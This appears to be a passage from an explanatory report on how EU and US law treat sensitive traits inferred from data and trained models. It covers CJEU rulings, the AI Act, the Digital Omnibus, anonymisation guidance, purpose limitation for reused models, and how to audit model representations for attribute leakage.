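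In the first case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation is processing of special category data. Lithuania required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a partner's name can show someone's sexual orientation. Article 9 was ambiguous because it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might require a closer link. The court refused to draw that distinction because it would weaken the protection the law is meant to give.

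The next case arose when Germany's competition authority challenged Meta's practice of collecting data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. A visit to a site about an illness or a political party can suggest something sensitive about the visitor, even if the visitor types nothing into it. According to the *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* page of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the court ruled in July 2023 that Article 9 applies if the processing allows such information to be revealed, whether about the user or anyone else.

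The CJEU added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company is trying to obtain it. It left the German court to decide whether Meta's data revealed sensitive traits. The CJEU also ruled that if a company gathers sensitive and ordinary items together and can't separate them when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

The most recent of the three rulings, the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024), deals with uncertain inferences. A pharmacist sued a competitor, the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, because customers who bought its medicines on Amazon had no chance to consent to the use of their health data. The medicines didn't need a prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else. The judges held that a customer's name, delivery address and order details are health data even if the medicine is only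 probably for the customer. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the seller must explain how it will use the data and ask for explicit consent.

The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had recommended the opposite answer, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes.

Regulators have also acted on data that implies a trait without stating it. In October 2026, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage reported a record Norwegian fine against Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft. Xandr had passed data about users of Grindr, a gay dating app, to many other advertising companies. Merely using the app suggests a person's sexual orientation.

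### How much must the data reveal?

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (2024) calls the pharmacy ruling a "probabilities test", but the CJEU did not say how high the probability must be. In the earlier example of heavy drinkers, a high disease score raised the chance that a patient drinks heavily from 20% to 43%. If the law required a probability above one half, the high score would not be protected as data about drinking, although it more than doubles the chance. If any change in the probability were enough, even a low score would count as data about drinking, because it lowers the chance to 11%, and almost every fact about a person would count as data about almost every trait.

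There is a good reason to protect an inferred attribute even when the inference is wrong. More than half of the patients with a high score don't drink heavily, and being treated by an employer as if they do may harm them at least as much as it harms the patients who do.

None of the three cases involved a trained model. The judges had in mind a deduction that an ordinary person could make from a partner's name, a website or a medicine, which they described as "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". It is unsettled whether this includes a pattern that only a neural network can find. Their reasoning suggests that it does, because they wanted a broad reading that keeps the protection effective. The answer matters much more for data that looks harmless, such as a shopper's purchases or the sound of someone's footsteps, than for the pneumonia model, since a patient's X-ray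 is health data anyway.

The rule on mixed collections could also affect representations. A representation may hold a person's race and diagnosis in the same numbers, so an owner can't simply delete the sensitive part. By analogy, the whole representation would need an Article 9 exception. However, the CJEU was discussing separate items of data, such as website visits, and has not applied the rule to a model's internal numbers.

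The legal test also differs from the one researchers use. Jayaraman and Evans asked how much a model adds to what an attacker could infer anyway, whereas the CJEU asks whether the data allow the conclusion at all. An organisation could show that its model reveals nothing beyond what imputation would and still be processing special category data, because the inputs alone reveal the trait.

### What the AI Act bans

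Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited marketing or using AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data means data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or way of walking. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, and it has an exception for some police work.

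The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. A call centre may not use a model to infer anger from employees' voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from using one on the voices of customers, who are not at work. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

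These bans are narrower than Article 9 because they depend on a system's purpose. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories. A model that detects pneumonia and happens to retain patients' race in its representations doesn't have that purpose. Someone who trains a probe for race on those representations and applies it to individual patients might well create a banned system. The list of forbidden traits also leaves out health, age and sex, so inferring an illness from a person's voice falls under the GDPR instead.

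### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not have counted as personal data for an organisation that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), the Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 CJEU ruling on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

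Under this amendment, a company that received a hospital's representations without names could have inferred the patients' race or drinking habits without the GDPR applying, as long as it had no realistic way to identify them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

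A draft that leaked shortly before the proposal would have limited most special categories to data that directly reveal a trait, reversing the three CJEU rulings. The Commission left that limit out of the final text and instead proposed an exception for AI. According to a Council of the EU note, the exception would apply, subject to safeguards, when an organisation developing or operating AI doesn't aim to process special category data but some of it is "residually processed". This would make the organisation's aim relevant, which it wasn't in the Meta and pharmacy cases.

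The exception may not fit overlearning well, even though nobody sets out to teach a pneumonia model about race. Its safeguards appear to be designed for sensitive records left in a dataset, which an owner can find and erase. A revised draft described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* would require owners to protect such data from further processing if erasing it took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. An overlearned trait is a pattern spread across the model, and the owner may not know it is there until someone runs a probe.

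The member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the new definition of personal data from early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that dropped the definition along with planned changes to the rules on automated decisions. But a file of German comments from March, the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), still contains recital wording under which information is not personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create rules.

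On 21 October 2026 the Council announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation and, with new safeguards, allows the use of sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification.

Privacy groups object mainly to another article, which concerns AI more generally. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the Council's text would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" by presuming that they have a legitimate interest in doing so. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's ordinary grounds for using personal data, but it does not lift the ban on using special category data, which also requires an Article 9 exception. The details of the AI exception therefore matter more for inferred health or ethnicity than the article noyb attacks.

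Other critics doubt that the reform would achieve its aims. In comments filed in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* documents, Latvia complained that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, wrote that the Commission's original proposals to simplify AI training would create more problems than they solved. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl reports that businesses have welcomed the drive to deregulate, but that Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects first. He also reports that Germany joined Austria and Estonia in voting against the Council's position, whereas noyb says Germany supported it.

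The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Parliament must agree on a position before it can negotiate with the Council, so the existing definitions and the three CJEU rulings still apply.

### Inferences in US law

The best-known American example of a sensitive inference comes from a 2012 *New York Times* article by the journalist Charles Duhigg, which reported that the retailer Target used purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant. In the part people usually retell, a father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant.

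There is better evidence that the pregnancy score existed than that the story about the father is true. A statistician who had worked on the score described it to Duhigg, whereas the story came from an unnamed employee, and nobody has publicly identified the family. Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the score led to the advertisements, since retailers also send such offers to people who aren't pregnant. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which ones. The article also doesn't establish how often the score was wrong, so it is poor evidence of how well such models work.

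The story has nevertheless influenced the law. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers information that a company uses to link a consumer to a health condition, even if the company derived it from data unrelated to health, and expressly includes "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". In its guidance, the state attorney general's office gives a retailer's pregnancy prediction score as an example. Under that guidance, a record of someone buying toiletries is not ordinarily health data, but an inference about the buyer's health is. Coverage therefore depends on how the company uses the purchases, whereas in the pharmacy case it was enough that the purchases could reveal something. Washington consumers can sue companies that break the law.

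California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer. In March 2022 the state's attorney general concluded in a formal opinion that a business must disclose these inferences to the consumer on request, including those it generated internally and those based on public records. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, but it must justify withholding an inference as a trade secret. The right to delete is weaker, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer.

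California also lets consumers limit the use of their sensitive personal information, but this right doesn't apply if a business collects or processes the information without the purpose of inferring consumers' characteristics. A company whose model accidentally learned its customers' ethnicity could rely on that exemption until it began to use what the model had learned. Under the CJEU's rulings, the company's lack of intent would not be a defence.

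At the federal level, the main tool is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair business practices. In December 2024 the agency announced settlements with two data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which it alleged had used phone locations to infer sensitive traits. Mobilewalla had allegedly sorted people into groups such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. The orders restrict the companies' use of sensitive location data, but because the cases settled, no court decided whether drawing the inferences was illegal.

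Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became chairman the following month, supported the parts of the cases about collecting and selling precise locations without proper consent. He dissented from the claim that sorting people by sensitive traits was unfair in itself, arguing that the law does not restrict what a company may infer from data it has lawfully acquired.

Several states, by contrast, have extended their privacy rules to inferences. Colorado's 2023 rules generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which are inferences that a company uses to indicate traits such as a person's religion, health or sexual orientation. Amendments to Connecticut's privacy law that took effect in July 2026 give people access to the inferences a company has drawn about them. Since January 2026, Californian regulations have required businesses to assess the risks before they use automated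 processing to infer, for example, a person's health from visits to a sensitive location such as a clinic.

### Can the law protect every inference?

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that none of these approaches solves the underlying problem and that inference undermines privacy law in two ways. First, most privacy laws rely on telling people what data a company collects and letting them accept or refuse. Target's customers may have agreed to share their purchases, but they could not have known that those purchases would reveal a pregnancy. Second, privacy laws give stronger protection to sensitive data, but Solove argues that it is nearly impossible to say which data are sensitive when a company can infer a sensitive trait from a combination of ordinary facts.

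Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that researchers could identify people's race from their Facebook Likes 95% of the time, their party 85%, and their drug use 65%. In the original study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, these figures are AUROCs, not the share of people the model classified correctly, so the result for drug use is only modestly better than chance. The figure for race also measures only how well the model distinguished Black Americans from white Americans.

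His argument about consent still holds after this correction, because a company can act on a weak inference as easily as on a strong one. His claim about sensitive data depends more on how accurate the inferences are. If a trait such as drug use is hard to infer from Likes, a law could reasonably treat Likes as sensitive for race but not for drug use. No court has explained how to make such a distinction, and it could change whenever someone trains a better model or obtains more labelled data.

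The usual objection to protecting inferences is that it would make almost all data sensitive. A plumber's customer list contains surnames and addresses, the same kinds of data that were enough to predict the ethnicity of millions of North Carolina voters. If the list counts as special category data, the plumber needs explicit consent or another exception to keep it. Plumbers would probably ignore such a rule, and regulators would enforce it selectively. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU spotlight* describes distinguishing regular from sensitive data as a key challenge after the three rulings. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* asks what limits, if any, remain on the notion of sensitive data.

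Solove acknowledges that privacy laws face a difficulty whether or not they recognise inferences. A company can easily evade a law that ignores them by inferring what it isn't allowed to ask, but a law that recognises all of them has no obvious limit to its scope.

Washington and Colorado avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what a company does with data instead of what the data could reveal. The plumber can keep the customer list and needs consent only to sort customers by ethnicity. But such a rule does little about secondary inferences that nobody has made yet. A hospital that shares representations containing patients' race has inferred nothing about anyone's race, so the rule might not apply until the recipient trains a probe. The CJEU's broader test could apply as soon as the hospital shares the representations, when the leak is still preventable.

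Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a different solution in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law protected inferences less than other personal data, partly because of rulings such as *YS and Others*, and that people need some control over how organisations evaluate them. Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which are invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used in important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

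Under the proposal, a lender that wanted to infer heavy drinking from a customer's shopping would have to justify using shopping records for this purpose and show that its predictions are accurate. A list of predicted heavy drinkers of whom only 43% drink heavily would probably fail the second requirement. A more accurate model might pass, but it would also expose more heavy drinkers. The proposal can therefore protect privacy only if regulators are willing to reject accurate inferences as unacceptable.

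The CJEU's Meta ruling has since settled one of the issues they raised. Special protection for inferred data does not depend on whether an organisation intended to learn a sensitive trait or on whether the data is reliable. The ruling did not create a duty to justify inferences in advance, and such a duty would work only for organisations that openly use inferences to make decisions. It would do little to stop someone who obtains a hospital's representations and secretly trains a probe on them, because that person would never submit a justification for anyone to challenge.

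## Does the law follow a trained model when it is put to a new use?

In the European Union, the law mostly stops restricting new uses of a model once nobody can realistically extract information from it about the people whose data trained it. The GDPR limits the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data, but it doesn't apply to anonymous information, and regulators accept that a trained model can be anonymous. The owner of such a model can then use it for purposes that the people in the training data never agreed to.

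### From psychiatric research to an insurance hotline

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier imagine a plausible case in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. A research group at a public university hospital wants to predict psychiatric diagnoses from people's voices. Patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings, which the group anonymises and uses to train a model that can detect signs of depression or anxiety disorders. An insurance company later obtains the model and runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for cover.

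Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, an organisation must state why it is collecting personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. The rule would normally stop the hospital from giving the insurer recordings with patients' names attached for setting prices. But organisations judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible, the law presumes that scientific research is compatible, and a person's consent can authorise a new purpose.

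Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider training, storing and running the model separately. Training uses the patients' personal data, so purpose limitation applies. The stored weights may be anonymous, especially if the group trained the model with differential privacy, and purpose limitation then no longer applies. Running the model on a caller creates new personal data about the caller, so the purposes the patients agreed to don't restrict it. Stronger protection of the patients' data by the hospital therefore leaves others freer to reuse the model.

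Callers do have rights of their own. A prediction that someone is depressed is health data, so the insurer would normally need explicit consent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that applicants have little choice, because the insurer will reject anyone who refuses. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a regulator could find such consent invalid. But violations are hard to prove and rarely reach court. They would be even harder to prove if the insurer built the voice model into a larger risk model that never displayed or stored the psychiatric prediction.

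The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite reports that UK Biobank shared anonymised data with insurance companies. Their example assumes that the hospital can anonymise voice recordings, which would be difficult because a voice can identify its speaker, so sharing the model is probably easier.

### Can a model be personal data?

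If a model's weights were personal data, purpose limitation would continue to apply to them. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued in *Algorithms that remember* that weights sometimes are personal data. They considered membership inference and model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker combines a model with some known facts about people in the training data to recover other facts about them.

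Veale and colleagues base their argument on the legal status of pseudonymised data, which remain personal because someone with the key can turn the codes back into names. They compare a leaky model to the coded file and the attacker's known facts to the key. One organisation need not hold both, because the CJEU ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that data can be personal even if someone else has the information needed to identify the person.

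If the hospital's model were personal data, patients could ask who had received it. The insurer might have to publish where it got the model, since it would have no practical way to contact each patient. Patients could also ask the hospital to erase their data from the model, but removing one person usually changes very little of what a model has learned. The right to object would cause more trouble, because a single objection might block all use of the model if nobody can separate that patient's contribution from the rest of the weights. Veale and colleagues think this would probably be disproportionate.

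They also advise against basing future regulation on their argument. They call it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, because people may want to know where a model has gone even if it doesn't leak. Regulators might also be unable to prove a leak without the other data an attacker would use.

The warfarin study, which they cite as an example, suggests that the argument may cover only a small part of what models reveal. Their definition requires an inversion attack to recover more accurate information about people in the training data than about others. The warfarin attack was only slightly more accurate for people in the training data. The rest of what it revealed came from a general pattern, and such a pattern doesn't make the weights personal data about the patients in the study.

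### When regulators accept that a model is anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed the question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asks regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for each person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators should consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology.

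The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should examine how the developer selected the data, whether it used protections such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including attribute and membership inference. The EDPB warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

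These conditions protect only the people in the training data, although the EDPB notes that models often make inferences about other people. The hospital's voice model could meet both conditions and still detect depression in any caller. A pneumonia model could count as anonymous even if its representations reveal new patients' race.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the earlier violation doesn't make later uses unlawful. Regulators can still act against the original training. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects any company that later uses it to check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation.

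Purpose limitation can prevent some reuse of a model if the developer plans that reuse before training begins. The EDPB expects developers to explain at that stage what type of model they are building, what it should do and, for example, whether they plan to sell it. A hospital that already intended to sell the voice model to insurers would be using its patients' recordings partly for that purpose, and would have to justify that. The rule offers much less protection if the hospital only thinks of selling an anonymous model years later.

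### The same data can be personal for one holder only

The CJEU complicated the legal position in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

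According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. If Deloitte could not realistically identify the people who wrote the comments it received from the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal data for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell those people that Deloitte might receive their data, because that duty arises when an organisation collects data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

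By analogy, a voice model that leaks its training data might be personal data for the hospital, which has the patients' files, but anonymous for an insurer that has no other information about them. Purpose limitation would then restrict whether the hospital could share the model, but not how the insurer used it. However, the case concerned written comments, and the court has not applied this reasoning to a model's weights.

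### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted more detailed draft rules, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), they would replace a 2014 opinion and follow the approach in *EDPS v SRB*. Under the draft, an organisation can assess the data separately for each party that might obtain them, or use a simpler, more cautious method that ignores differences between those parties. It can't treat data as anonymous merely because a contract forbids the recipient to identify anyone.

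The draft has three criteria, and data that meet all of them count as anonymous.

| Criterion | Data fail if |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | One person's record contains a unique combination of values |
| No Linkage | Someone could match a record to information about the same person in another dataset |
| No Inference | Someone could draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data |

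An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data being tested, and be something nobody could have obtained from general knowledge or population data.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both sources can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. This inference is specific and meaningful, even though neither source lists anyone's salary.

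In another example, which closely resembles the insurance case, a bank's anonymised records show that people with a certain combination of traits often fail to repay their loans. The bank uses this pattern to conclude that a new applicant is a high risk. The EDPB does not consider this conclusion meaningful, even though it could lead the bank to refuse the loan, because the applicant was never in the dataset and the bank is relying on a general pattern. The same reasoning would apply to an insurer using the hospital's voice model on a caller. The draft therefore leaves open the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe.

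When nobody can trace how an inference arises, the EDPB suggests removing the person's record, producing the data again and checking whether the inference still works. Suppose a voice model gives a patient, Alex, a 70% chance of having depression. If a version trained without Alex's record gives 69%, the estimate comes from a general pattern. If it gives 30%, the original model relied on Alex's record. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

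Jayaraman and Evans's hospital model exposed some patients more clearly than others. By this test, most of the inferences about the most exposed patients would not count as meaningful, because a model retrained without those patients still revealed the same trait. The other inferences might count, although retraining can also change a model's results by chance. The EDPB says a technique can succeed even if it works on only one person, but the attacker must have good reason to trust that result.

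Data that fail one criterion may still be anonymous, because a unique or linkable record may not identify anyone. Suppose someone can link a hospital's records to a second dataset that contains the same patients' sex, year of birth and partial postcode. The records may still be anonymous if several people share each combination and the second dataset adds nothing that distinguishes them. But if the second dataset includes names, the records are personal data for anyone who can realistically combine the two.

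The best encoders matched scans of the same patient so reliably that representations of brain scans would probably fail the No Linkage criterion if someone had other scans of those patients. Identifying the patients would then depend on whether the other scans had names attached or identified them in some other way.

The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. That may take a while, since an EDPB consultation about online platforms closed in October 2025 and the report on it was not published until September 2026 (EDPB, 2026). Genetic data is one difficulty for the final version. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that keeping a dataset away from patients' relatives doesn't prevent others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify the patients.

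### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy misused models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it offered to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos it should not have kept and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

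The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had allegedly collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 it obtained them from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them.

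These orders depend on how a company obtained or used the data, so the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone could extract personal data from the weights. According to the EDPB, European regulators can also order a developer to erase a model, but only if this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining the model without the unlawful data would solve the problem.

Deletion orders would not help much in the hospital case, because the researchers obtained the recordings lawfully. The FTC cases also ended in settlements, so no court decided how far the agency's power to demand deletion extends. Once a developer has publicly released a model's weights, an order against the developer can't recover every copy.

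### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers be allowed to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected, whether or not the model contains personal data. A second rule would require anyone who trains a model on an anonymised dataset to find out why the data were originally collected and keep to that purpose. Under these rules, the insurer could not use the hospital's model or its recordings to assess applicants.

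The main reason for the proposal is collective harm. Ordinary purpose limitation gives people some control over their own data, but data from a few hundred patients who join a study can be enough to estimate the mental health of millions of strangers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe estimating private information about a person from other people's data as a violation of predictive privacy.

They also argue that possessing such a model gives an organisation power over people even before it uses the model on anyone. The law should therefore restrict who can obtain the model, instead of waiting for individuals to complain about particular predictions. However, a doctor needs the same ability to detect depression in strangers. Restricting the purposes the model can be used for, rather than banning it, would preserve that benefit.

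Before training a model, a developer would have to consider how others might misuse it. If any possible use was high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. A regulator would decide whether the developer could publish a registered model's weights. The regulator could instead require hosted access, which lets people query the model without downloading it.

#### Enforcement

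Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's existing purpose limitation "rather toothless", partly because organisations assess their own compliance and regulators rarely intervene. Their proposal has some of the same weaknesses, since developers would state the purpose and carry out the first risk assessment themselves. A public register would help regulators find risky models, but it would not show whether an insurer had secretly copied one. Hosted access would make misuse easier to detect, although a customer who sent enough queries might be able to imitate the model.

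The proposal would protect callers from the reuse of medical research, but it would not stop an insurer from lawfully collecting recordings specifically to train a pricing model that predicts their health.

An important advantage of the rule is that it would cover secondary inferences nobody had foreseen. Suppose an employer repurposed a speech transcription model to detect depression, which might require only a small labelled dataset. Using the result to choose between job applicants would break the rule, even if the model's developer did not know that its representations contained such information. A regulator would not have to prove that the model leaked anyone's training data.

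#### The cost to research

The effect on research would depend on how broadly developers could describe a purpose. Poplin and colleagues predicted patients' risk factors for heart disease partly from photos taken to screen for diabetic eye disease. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose, and that wording would allow this use of the photos, while "screening for diabetic eye disease" would not. The broader wording might also let a health insurer argue that predicting customers' illnesses was part of managing their care.

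The paper is inconsistent about how strict the rule should be. Its formal definition allows only the original purpose, but a later passage also allows compatible purposes. Allowing compatible purposes would be easier for researchers to accept, but it would bring back the judgments about compatibility that have made the existing rule weak.

Tracing the original purpose may also be impossible. Many medical models started from networks trained on ImageNet, whose photos came from the internet, and nobody could find out why each person had posted them. Businesses would face a similar problem. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty programme data explicitly to train models.

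Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that their rule would benefit research, because patients would be more willing to volunteer data if they knew insurers could not use the results. This seems plausible, but the paper has no evidence on how many more people would take part.

#### Overlap with the AI Act

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier first released the proposal as a preprint in January 2024, before the EU had published the final AI Act, and then published it in a law journal in 2025. In the preprint, they criticise the Act for regulating particular uses of AI without restricting the transfer of a model from one use to another.

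The final Act addresses part of this problem by classifying as high-risk the AI systems used for recruitment and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Once the relevant rules take effect, an insurer that builds the hospital's model into its own pricing system will have to meet a developer's duties, including testing and documentation. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest using the Act's database of high-risk systems to record each model's purpose, which would avoid creating a separate register.

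The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to consider where their training data came from and, for personal data, why they were collected. But it does not require the new use to be compatible with that original purpose. An insurer could document that patients had provided their recordings for psychiatric research and, if it met the Act's other requirements, still use the model to set prices.

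## What should an audit of a narrowly scoped model test?

An audit should measure what each person with access to a narrow model could learn beyond the intended prediction, and compare that with what they could learn without the model. The tests European regulators ask for cover only part of this, because they are meant to protect the people in the training data.

### Listing who can see what

A model can be safe to share with one recipient but not with another, so the hospital should first list everyone who will receive the model or any of its outputs. The list might look like this.

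| Recipient | What they receive | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Labels for its customers | Inferring traits from labels |
| Other hospitals | Confidence scores for any X-ray they submit | Inferring traits, membership and group statistics; linking files by exact score |
| Research partner | Representations | Inferring traits with probes; linking scans of the same patient |
| Scanner manufacturer | Weights | All of the above; retraining the model to predict a trait |

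In its January 2026 guide, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, tells developers to consider people who should not have access as well as those who should. The hospital should therefore test its representations even if it plans to keep them on its own computers.

### Choosing the traits

The hospital should start with the traits that would harm patients most if someone inferred them. A standard list of age, sex and race would leave out some of these, such as the past treatment that a chest tube reveals.

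An audit should also test for traits that recipients can easily label. For example, a partner hospital knows which of its own patients smoke, so it could train a probe on their representations and apply it to everyone else's. If the hospital sharing the representations has altered them to hide one trait, it should test the others again, because hiding one can make another easier to infer.

### Setting the baseline

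The diagnosis alone may reveal something about a trait, and the audit should not blame the representation for that. He and colleagues give a formula for how much a yes-or-no label reveals about a yes-or-no trait:

baseline AUROC = 1/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2,

where *a* is the share of people with the trait who have the label, and *b* is the share of people without the trait who have it.

Suppose 70% of the smokers in an archive have pneumonia, compared with 30% of the other patients. The baseline is then 0.5 + 0.4/2, or 0.70. This is the chance of correctly telling a random smoker from a random non-smoker by guessing that the one with pneumonia is the smoker. In 49% of such pairs, only the smoker has pneumonia, so the guess is right. In 9%, only the non-smoker has it, so the guess is wrong. In the other 42%, the two have the same diagnosis, and a coin toss is right half the time. The guess is therefore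 right in 49% + 21%, or 70%, of pairs.

If an attack on the representations reached an AUROC of 0.75, it would show that they reveal something about smoking beyond the diagnosis. An AUROC of 0.68 would not show that they are safe, because the attack might have found a sign of smoking that is unrelated to pneumonia. That sign would be entirely new information, and someone who combined it with the diagnosis could reach an AUROC of about 0.78, assuming that the attack's scores follow bell curves.

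A better test compares only people with the same diagnosis. In this example, the diagnosis can't distinguish a smoker with pneumonia from a non-smoker with pneumonia, so an attack that relied on it would score 0.5, while one that used the new sign would still score 0.68. He et al. call the leakage that remains within a diagnosis "conditional leakage". They give the attacker the diagnosis during the test, even if the hospital doesn't plan to release it, so that the test doesn't underestimate what an attacker who knows it could do.

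An audit can use baselines other than the intended label. If recipients will also know patients' ages, the auditor should measure how well age and diagnosis together predict the trait. If they already have the X-rays, the auditor should compare the model with a classifier trained directly on those images. A probe on an untrained network shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the image itself rather than from what the model learned.

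### Two checks that passed a leaky release

He and colleagues used the New Zealand chest X-rays to test how common audits work in practice. In their scenario, a hospital takes representations from an encoder trained on chest X-rays, uses LEACE to hide information about chest tubes, and shares the result for detecting collapsed lungs. Two usual checks found nothing wrong with the shared representations.

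One way to check the erasure is to train a linear probe on the erased representations and see whether it does better than chance. The probe will always score exactly 0.5 on the patients used to fit LEACE, so a check on those patients would pass even if the representations revealed a lot about new patients.

The other check compares an attack with what can be inferred from the diagnosis alone. Collapsed lungs occurred in 88% of the patients with a tube and 11% of the others, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis gave a baseline of 0.89. The best attack on the erased representations scored 0.80, which suggests that they add nothing to the diagnosis.

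Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.80), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A hospital that relied on the two usual checks would have unknowingly released information about its patients' treatment.

The 85 pairs of face attributes gave a similar result. After LEACE, the average AUROC among people with the same intended label was 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage in place.

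Most of those face attributes had little connection to the intended label, though, and for them it hardly mattered whether the audit compared everyone or only people with the same label. The two AUROCs differed by about 0.003 on average. The choice matters much more when the trait and the label are closely related, as a treatment and the disease it treats usually are.

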